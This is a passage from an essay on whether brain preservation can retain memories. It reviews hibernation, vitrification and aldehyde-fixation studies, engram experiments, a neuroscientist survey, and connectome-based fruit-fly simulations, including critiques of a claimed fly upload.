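Cold has also stopped people's hearts by accident. In *Structural brain preservation*, McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) cite avalanche survivors as evidence that long-term memories and personality can survive a long period without blood flow to the brain, which halts its electrical activity. Such cases are harder to interpret than surgery because nobody tests the victims' memory beforehand or records their brain activity while they are buried. But they do suggest that surgical patients' recovery does not depend on anaesthetic drugs or a carefully controlled operation.

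Hibernating mammals go through something similar repeatedly. The 13-lined ground squirrel spends seven to ten days at a time in torpor, with its body only two or three degrees warmer than its surroundings, then warms up for about a day. *Pronounced Neuroplasticity in the Primary Visual Cortex of the 13-Lined Ground Squirrel* (Fultz, Mejias-Aponte and colleagues, 2026) compared the brains of squirrels that were in torpor, had just warmed up, or had not hibernated. In one type of neuron in the visual cortex, the dendrites were much shorter and less branched during torpor. About an hour and a half after the squirrels began to warm up, these neurons had on average 0.75 millimetres (65 percent) more dendrite and were the same size as in squirrels that had not hibernated.

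Each brain could be examined only once, so the comparison is between different animals, four in each group. It shows that the neurons regained their normal size, but not whether the same branches grew back.

Kazumasa Tanaka's team tracked the same dendrites in mice over time. Mice do not hibernate seasonally, so the researchers induced artificial hibernation by activating a brain circuit. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that firing in the hippocampus fell by roughly 70 percent and more than half of the synapses there disappeared. Large spines were as likely to vanish as small ones. After the mice recovered, many spines reappeared at the same places on their dendrites.

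The mice remembered what they had learned as well as before, and sometimes better, according to *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (2026). The tests measured, among other things, whether the mice froze in fear in the place where they had been trained but not in a neutral one, and whether they made correct choices in a spatial task. The patterns of hippocampal activity that represented places also survived.

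This experiment shows that memory can survive the temporary loss of many synapses, but not that it can survive a complete pause, since 30 percent of the firing remained. Some synapses persisted throughout, and experiments on memory storage may reveal whether the memory depended only on those. If it did, a record of a brain could omit many synapses without losing the memory. But if the memory also depended on the spines that returned, something other than the missing synapses must have marked where they belonged, and a record made during hibernation would need to include that marker.

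Torpor does not always remove synapses. *Torpor enhances synaptic strength and restores memory performance in a mouse model* found no loss of spines or branches after a single bout of natural torpor in mice. A drop in temperature and metabolism therefore does not always cause the losses seen in seasonal hibernators and in Tanaka's mice.

### Worms in liquid nitrogen

Even a deeply hibernating brain has some chemical activity, but there is almost none at −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans*, Vita-More and Barranco (2015) tested whether *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with around 300 neurons, could retain a memory after being cooled to that temperature.

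The researchers exposed young larvae to benzaldehyde, a smell the worms already like, for eight hours. Early exposure strengthens this attraction in adulthood. The next day they vitrified the larvae, which means cooling them into a glass-like solid without ice forming. Nearly all the worms revived after half an hour in liquid nitrogen. When the worms were adults, the researchers placed them in the middle of a dish marked from −6 to +6, with benzaldehyde at the +6 end, and recorded their positions over an hour.

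Among worms that had never been vitrified, the average position was 4.23 for trained worms and 1.34 for untrained ones. Vitrified trained worms averaged 0.72 lower than trained worms that had not been vitrified, but the difference was not statistically significant. Worms frozen slowly at −80 °C for two weeks also kept the preference, though only about 20 percent survived.

The experiment is better evidence that the memory survived than that vitrification did it no damage. A drop of 0.72 is about a quarter of the effect of training, and an average of seven tests per group could easily miss a real loss of that size. The memory is also very simple, depending on a single pair of neurons that relay signals between other neurons. Vita-More and Barranco say it is unclear whether the memory is stored in the structure of synapses or in some chemical state.

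*Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (Radomski and Vita-More, 2026) states that nobody has independently replicated the result. *Use of fine capillaries for cryopreservation of Caenorhabditis elegans by vitrification* (2023) also reports that vitrified worms kept a long-term memory, but Radomski and Vita-More apparently do not count this as an independent replication. The experiment is cheap and quick compared with most work on brain preservation, so it is surprising that so much still depends on it.

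### A vitrified mouse hippocampus

Mammalian brain tissue is much harder to vitrify than a worm. Ice breaks synaptic connections, so the tissue must first absorb high concentrations of cryoprotectants, chemicals that keep water from crystallising. These chemicals are toxic, and moving them in and out makes cells shrink and swell. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, found a procedure that slices of adult mouse hippocampus could survive. They added the cryoprotectants in steps, cooled the slices on a copper block chilled by liquid nitrogen, kept them vitrified for between ten minutes and seven days, then rewarmed them quickly and washed out the chemicals.

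Much of the tissue's function returned. It used oxygen at about 76 percent of the normal rate. Oxygen use was about as low in slices exposed to the same chemicals without vitrification, so the chemicals caused most of the loss. Neurons fired again and received spontaneous signals at their synapses as often as neurons in fresh tissue, though one type had become harder to excite.

The synapses could also still strengthen. The team applied rapid electrical stimulation, which in healthy tissue causes long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in synaptic response that neuroscientists widely regard as a basis of learning. An hour later, the response at one set of synapses was 158 percent of its earlier level in fresh slices and 138 percent in vitrified ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but each group had only seven or eight slices, too few to rule out a real reduction. A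 second set of synapses strengthened more in the vitrified slices than in the fresh ones.

German and colleagues then vitrified whole brains inside the skull by pumping the chemicals in through the blood vessels, which reduced the brains to about 70 percent of their normal mass. After one to eight days at −140 °C, they rewarmed the brains and cut slices from the hippocampus. Only about one attempt in three produced usable tissue, and the researchers acknowledge that their measurements may describe the best cases. In that tissue, the neurons fired and their synapses could again undergo long-term potentiation.

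No mouse woke up, and the slices naturally deteriorate after 10 to 15 hours. The team also didn't train mice beforehand and then look for traces of what they had learned. Long-term potentiation after rewarming shows that the tissue can store new changes, but old ones might still have been lost. German and colleagues argue that vitrification probably didn't distort synaptic strengths, because the balance between excitation and inhibition stayed normal. But that balance is a total over many synapses, so vitrification could have erased memories without changing it, by weakening some synapses and strengthening others at random.

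It would be more informative to train mice, label the neurons active during learning, and check after rewarming whether the connections between them were still unusually strong.

### Preserving structure without function

Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation preserves the tissue's structure better but does not keep the tissue alive. The laboratory pumps a fixative such as glutaraldehyde through the brain's blood vessels. The fixative forms chemical bridges between proteins, turning much of the cells' contents into a gel that holds its shape. The laboratory then adds a cryoprotectant and cools the brain until it vitrifies. Because of the bridges, the cryoprotectant distorts the tissue less as it enters.

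McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a rabbit brain in which electron microscope images taken after rewarming show well-preserved structures. The method won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation, which required that a microscopist be able to trace neurons' fibres unambiguously from one slice to the next, and that membranes and cell parts look as they should. The foundation's announcement, *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize*, says the next stage would require an intact pig brain of similar quality.

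The process ends the brain's biological function because fixative locks proteins together, so ion channels cannot produce spikes and cells cannot use oxygen. The momentary voltages across the cell membranes also disappear. In *Biostasis*, McKenzie and colleagues describe the general trade-off, in which fixation preserves the tissue's shape extremely well but alters its molecules. Nobody can currently undo those changes throughout a brain.

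A preserved rabbit brain therefore shows that a mammal's wiring can survive storage in a form that someone could later trace. To use that wiring for a revival, a laboratory would have to reverse the fixation or build something new from a record of the brain, and no one has done either. The prize also did not require anyone to recover a memory from the images, so the brain could have passed even if it had lost a feature that matters to memory but is invisible under an electron microscope.

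### What a pause tells us

Surgical patients can talk about their childhoods afterwards, but their brains may not have stopped completely. The vitrified hippocampus did stop, but nobody tested it for memories. The worms' nervous systems stopped and researchers tested their memory, but those nervous systems are tiny and the experiment needs replication. Together, these cases make it likely that long-term memories are stored in physical structure that persists without electrical activity. "Structure" here includes lasting chemical states as well as the shapes and connections of neurons, because these cases do not distinguish between them.

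These cases also do not show that memories can survive without the repair that synapses may need at body temperature, because cooling slows both the damage and the repair. This may not matter for cold storage, but it limits what the cases can show about how a warm brain maintains its memories.

The evidence about thoughts in progress is less direct. McKenzie and colleagues think short-term memory probably depends on fragile states of brain cells that current preservation methods cannot keep. Recovery after circulatory arrest fits this view, because the brain goes through a series of abnormal states instead of directly resuming the activity that the cold interrupted. Simulated cortex also soon lost all detectable trace of its saved state. But surgery is a poor test of whether thoughts in progress survive, because anaesthesia interrupts the patient's thinking before cooling begins.

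If Anna underwent such a procedure at noon, she would probably wake up still liking fish, but she would no longer be in the middle of deciding to order it. Her psychology would continue, but not from the exact state it was in when her brain stopped. Whether the pause itself could make her a different person is a separate philosophical question.

In all these recoveries, the memories stayed in the original tissue, so nobody had to read them out. The recoveries are therefore good evidence that an original brain could be revived, but they don't show whether a scanner could extract the same information or whether that information would work in another body or a computer.

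### Did it matter that the molecules were the same?

A critic can also point out that the original molecules stayed in place in every successful revival. Memory may depend on some detail of the original proteins that survives cooling but that no scanner would record. A copy would then lack that detail, even though a revived brain would keep it, so the revivals would be misleading evidence about copying.

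The original molecules did not all stay in place, however. During vitrification, cryoprotectants replaced much of the water in German and colleagues' slices, and water from the washing solutions later replaced the cryoprotectants. Sodium, potassium and other dissolved ions could also move in and out. The slices worked again, so normal firing and synaptic transmission cannot depend on keeping the same water molecules. The revived worms had to grow from larvae into adults, building much of their bodies from new food, and they still preferred the smell. In the hibernating mice, whole dendritic spines disappeared and grew back.

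These examples weaken the objection but do not refute it. In all of them, most of the brain's large-scale structure remained, including the cell bodies, the long fibres and probably many of the proteins at surviving synapses. Nobody replaced a worm's neurons with duplicates. A revived brain also keeps every detail that survives the cold, relevant or not, so its recovery cannot show how detailed a copy would have to be.

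Two molecules of the same type in the same state are physically indistinguishable, so a replacement protein would do the same job if a laboratory could put it in the right place and state. The difficulty is knowing which states matter. Living neurons replace their proteins all the time, so one way to find out is to see whether a memory lasts while the proteins that supported it are gradually replaced.

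## Experiments on where memories are stored

How detailed a record of Anna's memories has to be depends on how a brain that has a memory differs physically from one that does not. A good enough microscope could find the difference if it lies in which neurons connect and how strongly, but even a perfect wiring map might contain nothing about Lisbon if the difference lies in the chemical states of molecules inside individual cells.

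Neuroscientists call the lasting physical change that stores a memory an engram. *What is memory?*, a set of short reviews published in 2016, declared "a clear consensus" that engrams consist of particular assemblies of synapses that learning activates or forms. Many experiments support this view, but a few results suggest that memory also depends on something inside cells.

### Switching memories on and off

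Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, review a method for finding the cells involved in a memory. Strongly active neurons switch on certain genes within minutes. Researchers engineer mice in which one of these genes also triggers production of a light-sensitive ion channel, and use a drug to suppress this system except during training. Afterwards, mainly the cells that were active during training carry the channel, and light from an optical fibre makes them fire.

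After mice had received shocks in one box, the light made them freeze in fear in a different box where they had not been shocked. The same laboratory also created a false memory. It tagged the cells active while mice explored a harmless box, then reactivated those cells while shocking the mice somewhere else. The mice later froze in the harmless box.

These experiments identify the cells involved in a memory, but two memories can share cells. In *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams* (2018), mice had two linked fear memories that involved some of the same neurons. Using light to strengthen or weaken the synapses specific to one memory changed the recall of that memory only. A list of the cells in each memory would therefore omit the synaptic differences that keep the two memories separate.

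Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers erased or created memories. In 2015, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi's team labelled spines that had formed or grown while mice learned to stay on a rotating rod. Shrinking those spines with light disrupted the skill, but shrinking spines labelled during a different task did not. In 2019, Gisella Vetere's team worked with other mice, stimulating the nerve pathway for one smell together with a pathway for reward or punishment. These mice later sought out or avoided the real smell, which they had never encountered.

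### Why reactivating a memory is not reading it

In all these experiments, the researchers already knew what the mouse had learned, because they had trained it or chosen which pathways to stimulate. The light only triggers the mouse's own connections, which produce the recall. The mouse's freezing shows that it is afraid, but not what the box looked like. A laboratory that received Anna's preserved brain would have no tagged cells, no working circuit and no behaviour to observe, so it would have to work out the content of a memory from structure alone.

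The Carboncopies Foundation (2025), which promotes research on whole brain emulation, helps to publicise the Memory Decoding Challenge. The goal is to decode a non-trivial memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, from a static map of synapses.

It is not yet clear what a decoder should look for. In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tagged neurons that were active during learning and reconstructed them with three-dimensional electron microscopy. The tagged neurons showed no strong preference for connecting with one another, so searching a scan for tightly linked groups might not reveal an engram. Instead, they had gained connections through multisynaptic boutons (swellings on an output fibre that each contact several dendritic spines), whether or not the receiving cells had also been active. Other teams have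 found extra connections between tagged cells in other pathways, so the pattern may vary across the brain.

If Anna's restored brain had all the relevant structure and worked by the right rules, she could remember for herself, and nobody would need to decode her memories one by one. Decoding is useful mainly as a test. If a laboratory could read a password from a preserved brain, it would have shown that the record contained the password.

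### Recall after a drug blocks strengthening

Learning normally strengthens synapses, and the brain needs new proteins to make the change last. In 2015, Susumu Tonegawa's group tested whether a memory could survive without that lasting change. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* describes how the group gave mice shocks in a box and immediately injected them with anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein synthesis. The dose was moderate enough that the tagged cells kept making their light-sensitive channels.

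When they returned to the box a day later, the treated mice froze much less than untreated mice. Their tagged cells in the hippocampus lacked the stronger synapses and extra spines seen in untreated mice. Yet when light activated those cells, the treated mice froze just as much as the untreated ones. Tagged cells in one part of the hippocampus also remained unusually likely to connect to tagged cells in the next. Tonegawa's group concluded that the pattern of connections may store the memory, while stronger synapses help ordinary cues retrieve it.

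If that is right, a wiring map without synaptic strengths might preserve Anna's memories but leave her unable to recall them. She could hear "Lisbon" and think of nothing, even though her connections still stored the memory of the plate of pasta. The experiment therefore casts much more doubt on the importance of synaptic strength than on that of synapses themselves.

Researchers disagree about why ordinary recall failed. *Feedforward inhibition lets protein synthesis inhibitors block natural but spare optogenetic recall* presents a computer model in which inhibitory neurons block the signals from natural cues but not the effects of direct stimulation. In *Commentary: Rehebbilitating Memory*, Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2016) reply to a review that Tonegawa co-wrote. They agree that the drug leaves the memory in place and makes it hard to retrieve, but dispute that the missing structural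 changes are the cause.

The main criticism of Tonegawa's experiment is that the drug may have left some of the strengthening intact. In the 2018 study of overlapping memories, stimulating the relevant inputs to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, no longer brought back the memory after complete amnesia. *Protein Synthesis Blockade Prevents Fear Memory Reactivation* (2026) compared one injection of anisomycin with four injections over six hours. After one injection, the synapses between tagged cells had smaller spines than in untreated mice but were about as numerous, and light still produced fear. After four, the synapses were smaller and fewer, and light produced no fear.

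Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026), in *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, got a similar result by combining anisomycin with a second drug, cycloheximide. Light significantly increased freezing in the nine untreated mice and the eight given only anisomycin, but not in the seven given both drugs. The groups were small, and the researchers did not examine how the combination prevented recall. The stronger block on protein synthesis might also have reduced production of the light-sensitive channel, itself a protein, so that the light activated fewer cells. Tonegawa's group had checked for this problem at its lower dose.

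The newer experiments make it less likely that a memory can survive when learning has left almost no lasting change at the synapses. Bong-Kiun Kaang, who led the newer work, told The Asia Business Daily, in *IBS Identifies Synaptic Strengthening Between Engram Cells*, that the state of the connections can determine whether a mouse recalls a memory. But a mouse that fails to recall a memory may still have some trace of it in its cells. For Anna, it would be safer to record both the connections and their strengths.

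### RNA from trained sea slugs

A more radical possibility is that memories are stored mostly inside cells. *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* (Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested this in *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its siphon, a small spout, when touched. The researchers trained slugs with electric shocks to the tail on two consecutive days. A day after the last shocks, trained slugs kept the siphon withdrawn for an average of 56 seconds after a light touch, compared with about one second for untrained slugs.

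The team then extracted RNA, a molecule that cells use to carry genetic information and control genes, from the slugs' nervous tissue and injected it into untrained slugs. Each dose came from four or five animals. A day later, slugs given RNA from trained donors withdrew the siphon for an average of 38 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for those given RNA from untrained donors. Each group had only seven animals, but the difference was large. A drug that blocks DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that affects which genes are active, prevented the effect.

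RNA from trained slugs also made sensory neurons in a dish, but not motor neurons, fire more in response to the same current. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019), a review co-written by David Glanzman, the senior researcher on the RNA experiment, calls the transfer the strongest challenge so far to the synaptic account.

However, this memory has very little content. Sensitisation strengthens a reflex in general and does not link one particular thing with another. The RNA may simply have made sensory neurons more excitable, much as a hormone can put an animal on alert without containing any information about the danger. Carney (2018), in *An Emerging Role for RNA in a Memory-Like Behavioral Effect in Aplysia*, describes the effect as "memory-like", which seems about right. The evidence would be much more convincing if researchers trained two groups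 of slugs to respond to different signals and RNA from each group transferred that group's response.

RNA alone also seems unlikely to transfer a memory of Lisbon, because a change in one of Anna's neurons affects her thoughts through that neuron's connections, and another person's neurons have different connections. Still, the experiment gives some reason to record what is inside the cell nucleus. The DNA in a human neuron has about 56 million sites where methylation commonly occurs. At one bit per site, recording all of them in 86 billion neurons would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ bits. That is about a thousand times more than a map of connections and strengths, but less than a thousandth of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for protein complexes.

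### A time interval inside a single cell

Stronger evidence for storage inside cells comes from the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. If a tone always comes a fixed time before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. According to *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning*, animals can learn delays of about a tenth of a second to several seconds. The blink depends on Purkinje cells, large neurons that normally fire all the time and inhibit the cells they connect to. After training, the tone makes certain Purkinje cells pause, which lifts the inhibition and allows the blink.

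According to the usual explanation, the tone causes different inputs to reach the Purkinje cell at different times, and learning changes the synapses that are active at the right moment. *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* describes how Fredrik Johansson and colleagues removed those timing differences in 2014. They stimulated the input fibres directly instead of playing a tone, and stimulated the fibre that normally signals the puff of air instead of delivering the puff. The Purkinje cell still learned to pause at the right time, for several different delays. Blocking inhibition from neighbouring cells did not remove the learned timing. Johansson and colleagues concluded that the cell itself stores the delay, in some molecular form.

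The psychologist Randy Gallistel considers this result important evidence for his view that memory is molecular. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*, which he wrote with Johansson and others, starts from the fact that animals remember quantities, such as how long they waited. A memory must store such a quantity in a form that the brain can use in later calculations. Anyone looking for the engram should therefore ask which physical state encodes the number.

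Gallistel argues that a synapse's strength is a poor candidate for where memories are stored. In standard theories, that strength depends on how many times two events occurred together and on the delay between them. Many combinations of the two could therefore produce the same strength, so nothing could recover the delay from it. Molecules such as DNA and RNA, by contrast, can store a sequence of symbols compactly, and cells already have machinery that reads them.

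This argument is much stronger against storing a number in one synapse than against storing it in many. Artificial neural networks store quantities in the pattern of strengths across many connections, none of which contains the number by itself. Gallistel is right that nobody has shown in detail how a brain does this for a particular remembered quantity, but nobody has found a molecule that stores a remembered number either, or the process that would write and read it.

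Johansson's experiment also does not show that the memory is stored outside the synapses. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) models how a Purkinje cell could learn the delay through chemical reactions within each of its synapses. If it does, a record would need to include chemical details of the synapses, but perhaps nothing from the rest of the cell. A cell that learns when to trigger a blink may also store information differently from the cells involved in remembering a childhood.

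The example involves little information. Suppose a Purkinje cell can learn any delay from 100 milliseconds to one second, and can distinguish delays that differ by 10 percent. It could then distinguish about 24 delays, and storing one would take about 4.6 bits, roughly what a single synapse's size can hold. But the cell might store these bits in protein states that look the same under an electron microscope, so a scanner might miss them.

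### How a memory can outlast its molecules

Most proteins in synapses last days or weeks before the cell breaks them down. If a cell replaces half of a synapse's proteins every ten days, about one original molecule in a thousand remains after a hundred days. In 1984, Francis Crick asked how a synapse could then store a memory for decades.

Crick suggested that molecules could work in groups that restore one another's state. For example, a protein might have two identical halves, each of which can carry a chemical mark, and an enzyme might mark a blank half only if the other half is marked. When the cell replaces one half of a marked pair, the new half arrives blank, and the enzyme marks it. A pair with no marks stays blank. The pair stores one bit, which survives the replacement of both halves as long as the cell does not replace them at the same time.

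This mechanism can be very reliable. If each half of a pair lasts ten days on average and the enzyme takes one minute to mark a new half, the pair would lose its state about once in 200 years. If the enzyme took an hour, the pair would lose its state about once in three years. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a memory can last thousands of times longer than the molecules that store it.

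The proteins PKMζ and KIBRA may work in a related way. PKMζ is an enzyme that stays active without a continuing signal and helps keep synapses strong. KIBRA binds to it and holds it at the synapses that learning has strengthened. In 2024, a team that included Todd Sacktor and André Fenton reported that two drugs that block this binding reversed lasting synaptic strengthening and disrupted spatial memories in mice. Even month-old memories depended on the binding, though the original PKMζ molecules should have been gone long before then. The team proposes that new PKMζ keeps joining KIBRA at the same synapses, which preserves the pattern of strengthened synapses as the molecules are replaced.

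In 2013, two teams reported evidence against this account. They found that mice without the gene for PKMζ could learn and remember normally, and that a drug thought to erase memory by blocking PKMζ also erased memory in those mice. Supporters replied that a related enzyme takes over when PKMζ is missing. The 2024 experiments strengthen that reply. The newer drugs had no effect on memory in mice without PKMζ, so their effect in normal mice probably depends on PKMζ. But the mice without PKMζ still remembered, so brains must have more than one way to maintain a memory.

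Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that temporarily blocking protein synthesis six or more days after training does not affect recall. This is compatible with the continual replacement of synaptic proteins, since those already at a synapse can last through a short interruption.

If Crick's general idea is correct, Anna's memories do not depend on keeping particular molecules. Her brain has already replaced almost all the proteins in her synapses since she was five. A copy would still need the right kinds of molecules, in roughly the right numbers and states, at each synapse. Recording only the synapse's size might be enough if size reliably indicates those states, but nobody has shown that it always does.

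### Synapses that change without training

The synapses themselves also form and disappear. In 2015, Alessio Attardo, James Fitzgerald and Mark Schnitzer repeatedly imaged spines in the hippocampus of living mice and estimated that a spine lasts one to two weeks on average. If the average is ten days and the chance of loss is constant, about 5 percent of the original spines would remain after a month. Spines in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, often last much longer. In 2009, Guang Yang, Feng Pan and Wen-Biao Gan found that most spines that form early in life and survive the pruning of youth could last for much of a mouse's life, as could a small fraction of those that form during later learning.

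Surviving spines also change size. In 2008, Nobuaki Yasumatsu and colleagues found that spines in slices of rat hippocampus kept growing and shrinking even after drugs blocked the neural activity that normally drives learning. A scanner would therefore record some variation in spine size that experience did not cause.

Memories may survive these changes because they depend on a broad pattern across many synapses, so that most of the fine detail is irrelevant. Another possibility is that the brain stores a memory in more than one place, and other regions preserve it when the hippocampus loses its copy. Damage to the hippocampus often affects recent memories more than old ones, which fits the second explanation. Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer also point out that the mouse hippocampus seems to hold a memory for only three or four weeks, which is about as long as its spines take to turn over.

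If fine detail doesn't matter, the laboratory can tolerate many small errors throughout its record of Anna's brain. If she has several copies of a memory, it can tolerate large errors in one region but may still need an accurate record of another.

Experiments on hibernating mice suggest that some synapses matter much more than others. *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026), an announcement from WPI-IIIS, the Japanese sleep institute that took part in Kazumasa Tanaka's study, reports which synapses survived when the hippocampus lost more than half of them. Multisynaptic boutons, which Uytiepo and colleagues also found, and clustered engram synapses were more likely to persist. Tanaka told Live Science, in *Memory may not work how we thought*, that the network's overall architecture seems to matter more than sturdy individual connections.

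The result counts against the idea that every synapse has to survive, but it does not prove that the surviving clusters store the memory. To show that, researchers would have to remove only those clusters. Whatever guided the regrowing spines back to their old positions may matter too. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention similar regrowth in chilled brain tissue, and list the perineuronal net, a mesh of molecules around some neurons, among the structures that might store memories. The chemist Roger Tsien suggested in 2013 that holes in this mesh could preserve the positions of synapses for a lifetime, because its molecules may last much longer than those inside the cell.

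McKenzie and colleagues argue that because neural structures change while memories stay roughly intact, whoever repairs a preserved brain need not infer its original state exactly. This is reasonable, but natural changes may be a poor guide to how much error a brain can tolerate. When one synapse weakens in a living brain, others may adjust to compensate. A scanner's errors would not come with such adjustments, so a copy of Anna's brain could lose a memory even if its synapses differed from hers by no more than hers change in a month.

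### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists in 2024, partly to find out whether the consensus declared in *What is memory?* really existed. They wrote to 273 researchers who had published on engrams or related subjects, offering $75, and 33 responded (12.1 percent). They also wrote to 3,830 people from the abstract lists of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, offering $20, and 279 responded (7.3 percent). Of the 312 respondents, 230 finished the survey.

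Most respondents (70.5 percent) attributed long-term memory mainly to connections and synaptic strengths, but only 45.6 percent thought that anyone could read a memory from a static snapshot. These answers are compatible, because a memory could be present in the structure and still be unreadable to someone who doesn't know how the brain uses that structure. Some respondents (43.0 percent) thought that a reader might need information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

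Survey respondents also estimated how likely it was that a brain successfully preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41 percent, but answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. The median was 30 percent among engram researchers and 50 percent in the conference group, though the difference was not statistically significant.

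The median estimate was a 40 percent chance of creating a whole brain emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory behaviour if the laboratory had a preserved brain and recordings from other members of the species. It rose to 62 percent if the laboratory also had recordings from that individual's brain cells. This suggests it could be worth recording the activity of Anna's neurons before preserving them, if anyone could do so safely. The median respondent expected the first human emulation around 2125.

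The three researchers who ran the survey have an interest in brain preservation, and had already co-written a paper in favour of research on it. Emil Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, and Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited the tendency of enthusiasts to reply more often than sceptics. But the questions about preservation asked respondents to assume the procedure had worked perfectly, so the answers are not estimates of what would happen to a real patient.

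Even a representative survey would only measure what neuroscientists believe, and some respondents described their answers as "wild speculation". Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest a better test: build an emulation from an animal's preserved brain and see whether it remembers what the animal learned. If it did, researchers could then change one feature of the emulation at a time to find out which features the memory depends on.

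## Rebuilding a working brain from a record

To emulate a particular animal's brain, researchers would ideally first record how its neurons fire and respond to one another while the animal was alive. They would then chemically preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice and marks the synapses, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.

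To turn the map into a working model, researchers have to decide how readily each neuron fires, whether each synapse excites or inhibits, how strong it is, and how it changes with use. Electron microscope images show little of this, because they reveal few of the molecules that determine it. A computer then calculates the activity of the whole network from moment to moment. The researchers compare that activity with recordings they did not use to build the model, or connect the model to a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

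Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. Researchers very rarely have a wiring map and recordings of activity from the same animal, so they usually take the missing properties from other animals or make assumptions about those properties.

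### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the central brain of an adult fruit fly, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Every neuron follows the same rule. If v is its voltage above the resting level and g is the input it is receiving, then

dv/dt = (g − v)/T and dg/dt = −g/τ,

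where T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, g in each neuron it connects to jumps by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, upwards if the synapses excite and downwards if they inhibit. A neuron fires when v reaches 7 millivolts, then returns to rest. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to deliver spikes at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire. The 0.275 was the only number the researchers were free to adjust.

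Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons triggered a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs after the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths.

They then used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis if activated, and tested the predictions in real flies with light-sensitive channels. The model picked out 11 types, of which 10 worked, and missed four others. It was right about 101 of the 106 types, but always predicting no movement would have been right about 92. Still, finding 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false alarm is a success. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 percent were right, or 84 percent excluding these 106.

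The model also correctly predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, which was surprising because earlier work had suggested that they help attract flies to mildly salty food. When researchers activated these neurons with light, flies extended the proboscis less often to a weak sugar solution.

The model missed a cell type that seems to work by inhibiting an inhibitor. This is probably because all the model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model also missed a cell type that appears to depend on neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that it leaves out.

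### Giving the fly a body

In early 2026, the company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, released a video of a simulated fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and began to eat. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest achievement, a simulated fly body partly controlled by Shiu's brain model. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns what the body touches or tastes into activity in sensory neurons and runs the brain model. It then converts the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, into instructions such as "turn left" or "groom". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, convert these instructions into movements of the body's 87 joints. The team chose by hand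 how strongly each descending neuron affects the body. The video also shows activity in the fly's visual system, but this has little influence on what the fly does.

The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a real fly coordinates its legs with about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, none of which Eon simulated. Because the controllers already produce walking and grooming, the brain model could be replaced with a short script that grooms if there is dust, feeds if there is sugar, and otherwise walks forward, and the video would look much the same. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon and president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees.

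The critics are right about the video, and Eon's technical account is largely consistent with their objection. But the objection does not affect Shiu's feeding predictions, which the team tested in living flies without any trained controller.

A good control would be to give the simulated fly the wrong brain. If it still walked and fed normally, we could infer little about its wiring from its behaviour. *The cyborg fly* (2026) cites *The digital sphinx*, a paper on whether a worm's brain can control a fly's body.

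Other researchers are trying to get more of the behavior from the wiring itself. In 2025, Pugliese and colleagues activated descending neurons in a simulation to predict what each one does. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the brain's wiring into the controller that moves the body. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) uses a map that includes the nerve cord and involves no training, which removes two of the main objections to Eon's fly. *The cyborg fly* found that reflexes survived when engineered parts moved the body, but that coordination needed stand-ins.

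### The worm's missing signals

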